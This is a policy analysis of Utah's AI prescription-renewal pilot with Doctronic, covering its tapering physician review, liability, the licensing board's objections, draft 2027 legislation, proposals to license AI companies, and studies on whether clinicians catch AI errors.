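Boyd, the division's director Mark Steinagel and Doctronic's chief executive Matt Pavelle signed the agreement on 23 and 24 October 2025. The state published it as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). It lets the AI renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on a list of 192 and a licensed practitioner has already prescribed it. The AI may not start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew a controlled substance.

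A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and whether the drug is working. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it sends the renewal to the pharmacy, which is told that an AI produced it. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

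Physician review tapers off in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every renewal afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The pilot therefore starts with per-case approval and is meant to end with system-level approval. A perfect record in the first phase would be weak evidence for moving on. If physicians found no serious errors in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (the approximate 95% upper confidence limit, calculated as three divided by 250). Some of the 192 drugs might not have come up.

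The office has since tightened the first phase. Each group of medications now moves to the next phase separately, after physicians have reviewed 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has given its approval. If the groups are the nine classes in the original drug list, physicians will review at least 2,250 renewals before the whole list has left the first phase.

Sampling in the third phase would find errors slowly. Suppose the AI handled 10,000 renewals a month and got one in 1,000 badly wrong. That would be ten serious errors a month, and a 5% sample would include one every two months on average. By then the patient would already have the drug.

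Doctronic had a financial reason to want the review to taper. If a physician cost the company $120 an hour, two minutes of review would use up the whole $4 fee. Doctronic charged $39 for a video visit with a physician.

Doctronic must report to the office every month how many requests the AI accepted and refused, how often physicians agreed with it, and any complaints. It must also report any harm from a renewal that it becomes aware of, but a patient who ends up in hospital may never tell the company. The agreement names the measures for each phase but sets no score the AI must reach.

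### A named physician with less to lose

Each renewal carries the name of a licensed physician who works with Doctronic, whether or not that physician has seen it. The office calls this physician an accountable practitioner behind every order. But under the October 2025 agreement, the division will not take licensing action against a physician merely for being the named prescriber if the physician had no direct contact with the patient or another health-care provider. This removes the threat of discipline that usually backs a doctor's signature. Patients can still sue, because the agreement waives none of their legal remedies.

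The signed agreement has no insurance clause. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now says every company in the sandbox must either carry malpractice insurance that explicitly covers AI or self-insure, paying claims from its own funds. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the office also asks applicants to submit an insurance policy before the agreement is final. If a wrong renewal seriously harms a patient, a self-insured company can pay only what its own funds cover.

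### The licensing board objects

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board said that nobody had consulted it before the launch and that a refill is a clinical decision, in which a practitioner checks for side effects and new drug interactions and asks whether the dose is still right. It warned that patients who keep refilling without that assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

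The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), Steinagel and Boyd replied that several medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch and that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. They reminded the board that its role was advisory. They also objected that 11 of its 14 members had signed the letter outside a public meeting, which they thought went against the state's open-meetings law.

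They mainly defended the first phase, when physicians review everything. That did much less to answer the board's point that refills need clinical judgement, because in the third phase no physician would judge most renewals. Doctronic said publicly that it remained focused on safe and evidence-based expansion of access to routine care, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*.

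Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, backed the board in May. It argued that technology policy experts should not overrule a medical board on medical questions, and that physicians under pressure to work quickly might approve whatever the AI produced. It drew on an article by Sara Gerke and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which described monitoring a therapy, adjusting the dose and reassessing the patient as core medical work, better left to licensed professionals than to software.

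Public Citizen also criticised the evidence for such systems, and Doctronic's was limited. Its application relied on a study, co-written by Pavelle, of 500 urgent-care video visits in which the company's AI and the clinician chose the same treatment plan in 99.2% of cases. Treating a new complaint is a different task from judging whether someone should stay on a heart drug.

Public Citizen also cited Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health law who sits on the office's healthcare AI advisory group, for the concern that some AI vendors protect themselves by contract while patients struggle to get the records they need to find out what happened. Utah's agreement exempts Doctronic's AI from telehealth providers' duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. Doctronic promised to log every decision, but a log that the company and the state can inspect is less useful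 to a patient's lawyer than a record the patient can get.

### What the office changed

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy answered some of the criticism in its *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026. The memo deals mainly with whether the AI should have to see a patient's medical record. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but not whether the patient's kidneys are failing or a specialist wanted to stop the drug.

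The office conceded that this information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers. But it argued that ordinary practice is often no better informed. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill from the dispensing record, telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients they have never met, and covering doctors work through queues of refill requests with little individual review. The office admitted that there is little precise data on how closely doctors review refills. It was comparing the AI with hurried practice, whereas the board was comparing it with careful practice, a difference that also appears in other arguments over AI approval.

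Requiring a record or a telehealth visit would also exclude some patients the pilot is meant to help, since by one estimate 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The office therefore chose a weaker rule, which requires Doctronic to recommend that patients share their records or book a free telehealth visit, and to record the reason if they decline.

The office thought a strict rule would add only modest safety because the drug list already left out medicines that need routine laboratory tests. But the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug, and levothyroxine, a thyroid drug, which seems inconsistent with that reasoning. The same memo cites kidney function as a reason to check the records of patients on metformin, and lists thyroid tests among the useful information in a record.

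The memo also proposed tighter rules for riskier drugs. Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, the AI should ask about signs of bleeding and refer any patient who reports one to a physician. Patients taking either drug should also see a physician at about 90 days. Flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, and butalbital, a headache drug, came off the list. The board's members had raised several of these dangers publicly, so their expertise shaped the pilot only after its launch.

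Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. At $4 a renewal, the cap would nearly always be $200. The office wanted the malpractice disclaimer removed and the cap lifted for renewals in the pilot. It now bars companies in the sandbox from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm.

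### The FDA's silence

Utah can waive only its own rules. The agreement leaves Doctronic responsible for any federal permission it needs, so if the FDA decided the software was a medical device, the state agreement would not protect the company.

*AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) argues that the software is already a medical device under FDA guidance. Utah and Doctronic reply that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. By mid-April 2026 the FDA had not commented publicly on the pilot, and Doctronic said it had not been in contact with the agency. Utah's AI policy office says its agreements do not interfere with the FDA's authority, but that does not mean the FDA has judged the software safe. Bressman would prefer national standards for licensing clinical AI to a state-by-state system in which companies deploy first and study performance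 later.

### Early results

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gave a first account in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Where physicians disagreed with the AI, Doctronic judged the risk to the patient to be minor to moderate at most. Outside testers found ways a user might deliberately trick the system, though the office thought typical users were unlikely to be harmed. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

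The State of Utah's later slides for the licensing board, *Healthcare AI*, report that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and that the AI tended to be too cautious. The result is encouraging, but the slides don't give the agreement rate or the number of cases. The reviewers were physicians working with Doctronic, and someone who sees the AI's recommendation first may be more inclined to agree with it. The state has brought in an independent evaluator, whose findings should be stronger evidence.

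Utah expanded the programme before it had those findings. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) describes pilots in prescription renewal, acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. The new pilots could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026).

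The acne pilot goes further than Doctronic's because its AI can diagnose and start a treatment, though only with creams and other drugs applied to the skin. Its safeguards are also stricter. At first, two independent physicians must approve each prescription. The AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time before they can review prescriptions after they are issued instead. A severe adverse event returns the pilot to full physician review.

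### The draft law of November 2026

On 24 November the office and Representative Dave Shallenberger published draft legislation for 2027, which the office calls "not set in stone". The draft sorts clinical AI into three classes by what happens before a clinician decides, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026).

| Class | What the system does | Where it may operate |
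| --- | --- | --- |
| Assistive | Drafts notes or suggests a diagnosis, and takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides | Anywhere |
| Directive | Acts before a provider reviews the action, under an approved written protocol | Only in the sandbox |
| Integrated autonomous | Diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review | Only in the sandbox |

Meaningful review requires a licensed provider to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches them, with the authority to change or reject it. Five practices do not count:

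- checking a sample of outputs
- checking an output only once the patient has already received it
- making sure that the software worked or the paperwork was filled in, and nothing more
- letting the output go ahead unless a clinician stops it
- review by a clinician with too many outputs, too little time or too little information

By this definition, most of the oversight planned for Doctronic is not review, because the second phase relies on checks after the fact and the third on samples. The first phase would count only if the physicians had enough time and information, and the office acknowledges in its memo that a dispensing record can show little. The fifth exclusion would also rule out reviews as hurried as Cigna's.

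The draft still allows systems that nobody reviews in this sense, as long as they stay in the sandbox. It stops a company from escaping the stricter rules by describing an autonomous system as physician-supervised. The line between the two sandbox classes is less clear, since a system that prescribes under a protocol, with physicians checking afterwards, seems to fit both.

The law would presume that a clinician who relied on a mistaken AI output met the standard of care, as long as nothing the system displayed could reasonably have exposed the mistake. A patient could overturn the presumption by showing that a reasonable provider would have caught the mistake. A jury would decide that question, and experiments with mock jurors suggest that their answers depend heavily on what they hear about the AI. The presumption doesn't protect the hospital or the developer.

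This would make clinicians less likely to take the blame for errors they could not have seen. It might also encourage them to accept the AI's output, since Nonalgorithmic describes no matching presumption for a clinician who rejects an output that turns out to be right. The draft partly offsets this by providing that neither using AI nor declining to use it is in itself a breach of the standard of care. It would also bar hospitals from requiring clinicians to use an AI tool as a condition of employment.

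When a system acts before a clinician reviews its output, anyone who controls it counts as a health-care provider and can face a malpractice claim. Controllers include the developer and anyone else with the right or ability to set up, steer, limit or switch off the system. The patient could collect all of the damages from a single controller. A hospital that configures a vendor's system might be a controller and, on a literal reading, so might the technologist who sets its threshold.

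The draft would also bar sandbox agreements from waiving malpractice liability. The same approach would require hospitals to record in writing which version of each tool they run, who may act on its output, who is told about failures and who is legally responsible. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Work* describes the office's aim on liability as putting responsibility "where the real decision was made". That aim is hard to reconcile with naming a prescriber who never sees the prescription.

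### Who gained authority, and who lost it?

The AI office gained the most authority. It helped decide two medical questions, which drugs the AI could renew and how much physician review was enough, though it took advice from clinicians and needed the licensing division's signature. Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* calls the pilot a significant departure from traditional state controls on medical practice.

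The board did not know that the power to decide was in dispute. Its members had the professional standing that Abbott and Larson thought an occupation needs, but the state had given that power to someone else. After the board complained, it got a working group that comments on new proposals, and the office has asked for its help with about 40 of them. The group's slides, State of Utah's *AI in Clinical Medicine*, still list the lack of a defined pathway for board review as a gap. The November draft keeps the sandbox agreement between the company, the office and the regulating agency, so the board would still have no veto.

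The patient's original doctor also lost some control, because Doctronic's workflow has no step where that doctor approves the renewal, and difficult cases go to Doctronic's physicians. Pharmacists gained a chance to question the AI's decisions, but if they come to distrust those decisions, they may end up checking them without pay.

Other states may face the same dispute. Delaware, Kansas and Texas had also enacted sandboxes for healthcare AI by June 2026, and seven more states had bills pending, according to *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (Brad Sherman Regulatory Conference, 2026).

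### The pilot and the draft on the four tests

| Test | Pilot, first phase | Pilot, third phase | Draft law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can the approver judge the case? | Yes, with enough time, though perhaps without the medical record | Nobody judges most cases. The office judges the system. | Review counts only if the clinician has the time and information |
| Can they refuse? | Yes, but the reviewing physicians work with Doctronic | The office can end the pilot at any time | Reviewers must be able to change or reject an output |
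| Can outsiders name them? | Yes | Yes, but the named physician may not have seen the case | Hospitals must record who answers for each tool |
| Do they bear a consequence? | The physician and the company can be sued | The company can be sued, and the named physician is shielded from licensing action | Whoever controls a system that acts before review can be sued as a provider |

The third phase does worst on the last two tests because the person whose name is on the prescription did not approve it. The draft would fix much of this by holding the company accountable as a provider. It would not apply to the office, which approves the system and decides when physicians can stop reviewing each renewal. Under Utah's sandbox law, the state is not responsible for claims arising from a pilot, and Doctronic also agreed to cover any such claims against the office and the licensing division. If the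 office relaxes review too early, a patient can sue the company, but the officials who approved the change will be accountable mainly to the legislature.

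## Should the company behind an AI hold the licence?

In the last phase of Utah's pilot, the AI will renew most prescriptions under the name of a physician who never saw the request. Several proposals from 2026 would drop the physician's name and license the company or its AI system directly. An American vendor has had nearly the same authority for one medical test since 2018, although it isn't called a licence.

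### An eye test that no doctor reads

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, long before the patient notices anything, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations, which many miss. IDx-DR, which its maker now sells as LumineticsCore, lets patients have this examination at their family doctor's office. An assistant photographs the patient's eyes. If the pictures are good enough, the software produces either a referral to an eye specialist or a recommendation to retest in a year, and no clinician has to look at the photographs.

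The FDA authorised the system in April 2018, after a trial that Abràmoff and colleagues published the same year. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, where the staff who took the photographs were new to the job and had four hours of training. An independent reading centre graded a more detailed set of images to establish who had the disease. Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the software caught 173 of them (87.4%). It cleared 556 of the other 621 (89.5%). The trial plan had set minimums of 85% for the first rate and 82.5% for the second. The independent grading matters because Michael Abràmoff, an ophthalmologist, founded the company, which paid for the trial.

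The software told 25 people with the disease that they were clear. But the disease usually worsens slowly, so the next annual test may catch it. Some of those people would also have had no examination without the software. In a 2024 trial, Wolf and colleagues randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an AI eye test at their clinic or a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed an examination within six months, compared with 22% of the referral group.

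Abràmoff argued that a company whose software makes the diagnosis should also take the liability for it. IDx said it accepted responsibility for its system's diagnoses when clinics used it as instructed, which the FDA had not required, and it carried malpractice insurance. The AMA adopted the same principle as policy in 2019. Other vendors don't necessarily accept this liability. Doctronic's original terms of service capped it at $200.

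The AMA also runs the list of billing codes that American insurers use. In 2021 it added a code for retinal images that software analyses on its own, and Medicare set a national price of about $45 the following year. So the country's largest doctors' association helped insurers pay for a diagnosis that no doctor had made. Clinics were slow to take it up. Wu and colleagues found only about 15,000 insurance claims for the test by mid-2023, although more than 30 million Americans have diabetes.

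IDx-DR was in some ways an easy device to authorise. It looks for one disease, experts agree on what counts as the right answer, and a positive result leads to a referral to a specialist rather than to treatment. The FDA authorised it without making the company a practitioner, and the family doctor still looks after the patient.

### A licence for the company

The Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would create a new kind of health-care provider, a company with a state licence to deliver care through AI. At the highest level of autonomy, the AI could diagnose and treat patients and prescribe anything except controlled substances, with no human involved in the individual case.

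Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, founded the institute. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), legislators introduced earlier versions of the bill in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, and neither passed. The institute published version 2.0 in August and version 2.1 in September, keeping the terms critics object to most. The *Clinical AI Services Act* from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) is a draft of the bill for ALEC's members to debate. ALEC circulates model laws among mostly conservative state legislators.

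Suppose a company applies on 1 January for a licence to run an AI that treats sinus infections. The state official in charge has 30 days to ask for missing documents and another 90 to decide, which takes the case to 1 May. An ethics review can add 30 days. If the official misses the deadline, the company can swear that it meets the requirements on insurance, safety and reporting, and automatically receive a provisional licence. That licence lasts 90 days or until the official decides, whichever comes first. If the office is overworked, an AI could therefore treat patients for three months based only on the company's sworn statement.

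New companies normally hold a provisional licence for two years. During that time the official can limit the AI to certain counties, conditions or numbers of patients, and can require physicians to review a set number of cases first. To earn a full licence, the AI has to perform at least as well as a reasonably prudent human practitioner in the same specialty.

However, the limits on location and patient numbers do not apply to "high need" patients who consent and have a physician's referral or attestation. These include people with several chronic diseases and people in areas short of health professionals. The trial could therefore grow fastest among patients who are harder to treat or have fewer doctors nearby to notice a mistake.

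The bill makes it hard to tighten the rules later. Any general rule or safety benchmark that significantly narrows what licensed AI may do, or makes it harder to enter the market, would need written evidence of a safety risk and the votes of two-thirds of a nine-member advisory board. The governor appoints the members and can remove them at any time. Four are licensed health-care practitioners, one represents the public, and four are experts in fields such as AI, health technology or regulation. A restriction would need six votes, so the four experts could block one that the other five members wanted. Loosening a rule does not require a two-thirds vote. The official could still impose conditions on a single company without a vote, but other licensing boards could not restrict doctors' reliance on a licensed AI.

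While a company is in the trial phase and substantially complies with the act, the bill caps its non-economic damages, which compensate for things like pain. Each state would set the cap. The company would still pay in full for medical costs and lost earnings, and the cap would not apply to gross negligence. Many states already cap such damages for human doctors. A cap is hardest on patients with little income to lose, such as a retired person left in constant pain.

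Each company running a supervised or fully autonomous AI must also appoint a physician as medical director to oversee the AI's safety protocols and quality of care. The post carries no "per-se professional liability" for what the AI does. A patient could probably still sue a director for neglecting that oversight, but would have to prove the neglect.

### A licence for the system, or for one task

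Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a different kind of licence in the medical journal *JAMA* on 29 April 2026. Bergman told Penn LDI, a health-economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that the AI would first have to match or beat the median score of recent human candidates on the three-part exam American doctors must pass and any relevant specialty exams. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases, much as new doctors do in residency. If it did well, it would get a licence for defined tasks in that setting, to be renewed every year or two.

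Bergman's example is a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its physicians. The AI there might take patients' histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician. Doctronic's AI already does more than this in Utah.

Very few systems would fail the exams. Nori and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 scored more than 20 percentage points above the pass mark on the doctors' exam, and models have improved greatly since. Exam questions also supply the relevant facts, whereas a patient may leave out the one that matters. Most of the protection would therefore come from the supervised period, and would depend on how many cases clinicians review and how carefully.

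Tying the licence to a setting is a good idea, because a system that works in one hospital may fail in another. Bergman draws this lesson from the sepsis program that missed two-thirds of cases at Michigan. But the Cicero act would generally require a state to recognise a company's unrestricted permission from another state with similar rules, without a new trial period.

Bergman and his co-authors want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight in the federal health department, pay for it with developers' fees and make its certificates binding on the states. The states would keep control of matters such as supervision and enforcement. A single office would stop companies from seeking approval in the most lenient state, but creating it requires an act of Congress, and the states are acting sooner.

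The AMA published its own framework for AI agents in October. Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, reports that it poses four questions, among them what an agent may do and who is responsible for it. The AMA accepts that an AI could earn clinical authority through evidence, and even uses the word "licensure". But a footnote that Nonalgorithmic quotes defines this as permission for a system to work in a defined clinical capacity, "not licensure to practice medicine". A separate brief from the AMA deals with liability, according to Muoio (2026), in *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*

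This distinction protects the doctor's position as well as the patient's. In *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), the AMA wants physicians to help decide which responsibilities stay with them and which can safely go to technology, a role Abbott would call intellectual control.

Some AMA members wanted a stricter position. A resolution in AMA (2026) called for model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". The FSMB represents the state boards that license and discipline doctors. The AMA did adopt a policy that AI tools must work within a physician-led team, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*.

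The federation has moved towards stricter rules. Its guidance emphasised human accountability (FSMB, 2024), and FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026) describes a group formed in May to draft recommendations on AI in medical practice. In July, critics used Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026) to ask the federation to consider whether AI sold as clinical support now amounts to unauthorised practice of medicine.

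The federation's December recommendations call for physician-level standards for AI that diagnoses patients or renews prescriptions, according to *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI* (Landi, 2026). The recommendations have no force unless state boards adopt them, and Utah's experience suggests that a board with only an advisory role may struggle to impose them.

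| | What gets permission | Who judges competence | What happens after an error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IDx-DR | A device, for one test | The FDA | The company has accepted liability, and the FDA can act against the device |
| Cicero act | A company, as a health-care provider | A state official, using published benchmarks | The patient can sue the company, and the official can fine it or revoke its licence |
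| *JAMA* framework | An AI system, for defined tasks in one setting | A new federal office | The licence may not be renewed, and the institution using the AI shares responsibility |
| AMA framework | A clinical function of an AI system | Whoever adopts the framework | Developers, health systems and physicians each answer for what they control |

### Who would pay?

Sedasys failed despite having permission, because the hospitals that bought it did not keep the savings. Under the Cicero act, insurers could not refuse a claim solely because a licensed AI provided the care, if they would have paid a human for it. State health programmes would normally pay for results or per patient rather than for each service, which removes the incentive to order unnecessary tests. Paying this way also gives the company a reason to do too little, since a follow-up visit would cost it money and earn it nothing.

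Medicare is a larger potential source of revenue. In 2025 Senators Mike Rounds and Martin Heinrich introduced the Health Tech Investment Act, which would have Medicare pay separately for FDA-cleared AI services in hospital outpatient departments for at least five years. Because the bill requires FDA clearance, it would help a product like IDx-DR but not a company with only a state licence. The Cicero act would have states use their own funds to pay for services provided under a state licence until the federal government agrees to contribute.

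### Doctor shortages and professional turf

Supporters of licensing AI begin with patients who can't see a doctor. Bergman argues that AI which helps clinicians work faster can only get more out of the clinicians a country already has, and that the extra patients may burn them out. In his view, only systems that handle some care with little or no supervision can close a shortfall of tens of thousands of physicians. The Cicero Institute adds that long waits harm patients, so a regulator who delays a useful system harms them too. The eye-test trial in young people is good evidence for this argument, although reading a photograph of the retina is much simpler than caring for a sick patient in a rural clinic.

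The institute also wants regulation to protect public health and not "the economic interests of traditional healthcare professions". That concern has some basis. In the 2000s, North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, sent dozens of letters ordering non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that the board was not immune from antitrust law, because the state had not properly supervised it. A medical board deciding whether an AI may compete with doctors would have a similar conflict of interest.

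The Cicero act replaces that conflict with another. Its rules on board membership do not exclude people who work for AI companies, and four such people could stop the state from tightening a safety benchmark. The antitrust case suggests the more modest remedy of having disinterested officials supervise the board. The act already gives a state official the final say on licences, so the two-thirds vote mostly limits the official, who is best placed to be disinterested.

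Critics say that the bill protects vendors, and an earlier memo from its promoters supports them. The Cicero Institute's *Unleashing Clinical AI* (2026) promised "legal certainty for investors" and a way for startups to avoid years of waiting for federal clearance. Clear rules can help both patients and investors, since no insurer will cover a company whose legal status is unclear. But the damages cap and the automatic licence help the company at the patient's expense.

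The act would let most of the unregulated health apps people already use continue without a licence, which weakens the institute's argument that licensing would bring AI care inside the system. It exempts AI that only offers advice, including advice given directly to patients, unless the condition is critical or urgent. A chatbot that suggests what might be causing someone's rash would need no licence. The act would regulate companies that want to prescribe and bill.

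### How do you discipline a company?

Azra Bihorac, the physician who writes Nonalgorithmic, objects that a regulator can question a doctor about a decision and punish that doctor for it, whereas the Cicero licence would belong to a company and software would make the decision.

The company would at least be easy to identify. It must register an official who receives legal papers and certifies its reports, and under the act, treating a patient creates the same kind of legal duty a doctor has. Bringing a case is much harder for a patient harmed by an ordinary chatbot.

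Getting an explanation is harder. The company would have to save a copy of each version of its system for two years so that an investigator could replay a particular patient's case. In one respect this is better than questioning a doctor, who may misremember the case or invent a reason afterwards. But the requirement does not cover components that the company cannot access, and the act gives general-purpose language models as an example. If a company builds its service on another firm's language model, investigators may be unable to replay the part that made the mistake. Companies could also delete the saved versions after two years, even though the act makes them insure themselves against late claims until a year after the state's deadline for malpractice suits.

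Of the four tests, judging the case is the hardest for any of these licences to meet. With full autonomy, no person judges the individual patient, so people can only judge the system. The *JAMA* framework does this best, because clinicians would watch the AI treat patients in the place where it will work. Under the Cicero act, an AI could start without such a check if the official missed the deadline or did not ask for one.

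The power to refuse is weak too. The state's official may deny a licence, but the act requires officials to presume that AI services are authorised unless the officials identify a specific safety risk backed by data. A doctor applying for a licence gets no such presumption. Patients could refuse an autonomous AI and look for a human practitioner, but that would help little in a county with no doctors. They would also have no right to a human review of the AI's decision, because the act gives that right only to patients of supervised systems.

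A company can be sued, fined or closed for its errors, but its insurance may not cover an error that harms many patients at once. The act gives $1 million per claim and $3 million in total as an example of adequate malpractice cover, though it directs companies to allow for the number of patients they treat. One faulty update could injure ten people in a week. If each had a claim worth $1 million, a policy of that size would pay $3 million and the company would owe the other $7 million, which a startup may not have.

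Scale also makes suspension, the heaviest punishment, harder to use. If a board suspends a doctor, a few thousand patients at most need someone else. Suspending an AI provider could leave every patient it serves in the state without care on the same day, particularly in places that licensed it because they had no doctors. Companies must file a plan for closing down, but the plan won't help where there are no clinicians to take over. An official might therefore reasonably let a mediocre AI keep running, and a company that expects this may spend less on safety.

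Revoking a company's licence also might not stop the people responsible from getting another. The act requires criminal background checks on the main owners and the medical director, but running a company that gave bad care is not usually a crime. The same owners could pass the checks and get a licence for a new company, unless the official took their record into account.

Medical boards worry about corporate control even when no AI is involved. Many states bar companies from practising medicine, partly to keep shareholders from influencing treatment. In May the federation approved a report on outside influence over doctors' decisions, according to Hooper Lundy's *FSMB Sharpens Regulator Focus on Corporate Influence*. The Cicero act waives the bar for licensed AI but requires other safeguards, including a duty of loyalty to the patient, a ban on advertising during care and audits of referrals.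 A company could still send patients to its own pharmacy if it had an objective reason, such as a lower price, and disclosed the connection.

Other regulators have licensed organisations while still holding the people in charge responsible. The SRA authorised Garfield as a firm but required named solicitors to answer for what its software produces. American law holds a named director responsible for the results that a laboratory's software releases, and can bar that director from running another laboratory. The Cicero act already requires a medical director with much the same role. If that director faced a similar ban, the company could still get a licence, and a physician inside it would have a personal reason to refuse an unsafe release.

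## Do human approvers catch the AI's mistakes?

A professional's approval protects people only if the professional notices when the AI is wrong. Most experiments on this involve doctors. Doctors with AI help usually do better on average than doctors without it, yet they miss a large share of the AI's mistakes. Their average can still improve because a good system is right most of the time, so someone who nearly always agrees with it will usually be right too.

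### Experiments with wrong advice

In the experiment closest to everyday sign-off, Biro and colleagues in 2025 asked 20 primary care doctors to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and edit them where necessary. Four drafts contained a serious error. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and between seven and nine sent the faulty reply unedited. One draft treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug, and only five doctors noticed. Only one doctor caught all four errors, and 18 of the 20 said afterwards that they trusted the AI.

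The simulation measured how many errors got past review, but not how many the doctors would have made if they had written the replies themselves.

Wrong advice can mislead even doctors with training in AI. In a 2025 trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output, diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Researchers gave half the doctors its real recommendations and the other half a version with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, they lowered the average score on those cases by about 23 points.

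About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger. The trial cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none because it had no group working without AI.

In an experiment, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem chosen because the AI handled it badly. Consultants with AI finished faster than those without it but were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer (cited in Lijo, 2026, *Counting the Bandages*).

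Experience helps approvers catch an AI's mistakes, but experienced approvers still miss many. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms, each with a rating that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the AI's rating was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly, though there were only five of them.

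Researchers usually attribute these results to automation bias, or too much trust in a machine's output. Lijo notes that the consultants may instead have sensibly chosen to check less because little was at stake in the experiment. The same could apply to doctors handling imaginary patients.

### Do citations help?

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sources make an AI's answers easier to check. In the study, 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

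In 48 decisions the doctor started out right and the AI was wrong. When the doctor thought none of the sources supported the AI, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions. When they thought at least one source did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign convincing sources at random, so the questions with persuasive wrong answers may have been harder. Still, a relevant-looking source seems to reassure people more than it should. The law firm partner was reassured in much the same way when they confirmed that all six authorities in a trainee's AI-assisted note were real, and then signed it.

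### When people and AI do better together

The best evidence for combining people and AI comes from breast screening. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each image for risk, then two radiologists read the riskiest images and one read the rest. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the trial, in which radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. AI support also reduced their reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76), so the extra detection did not come with more missed cancers.

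A radiologist still read every image in MASAI, so the trial is good evidence for replacing the second reader of low-risk images. It doesn't test what happens when no radiologist reads those images.

AI has also helped during colonoscopies, where software marks possible growths on the screen. In a trial with 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients when they used the software and 40.4% when they didn't. The doctor can look at the marked spot and dismiss a false alarm within seconds. Checking a proposed diagnosis or a contract clause takes much longer.

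The results are more mixed when doctors have to reason through a whole case. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, according to *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but they did not clearly beat the AI working alone.

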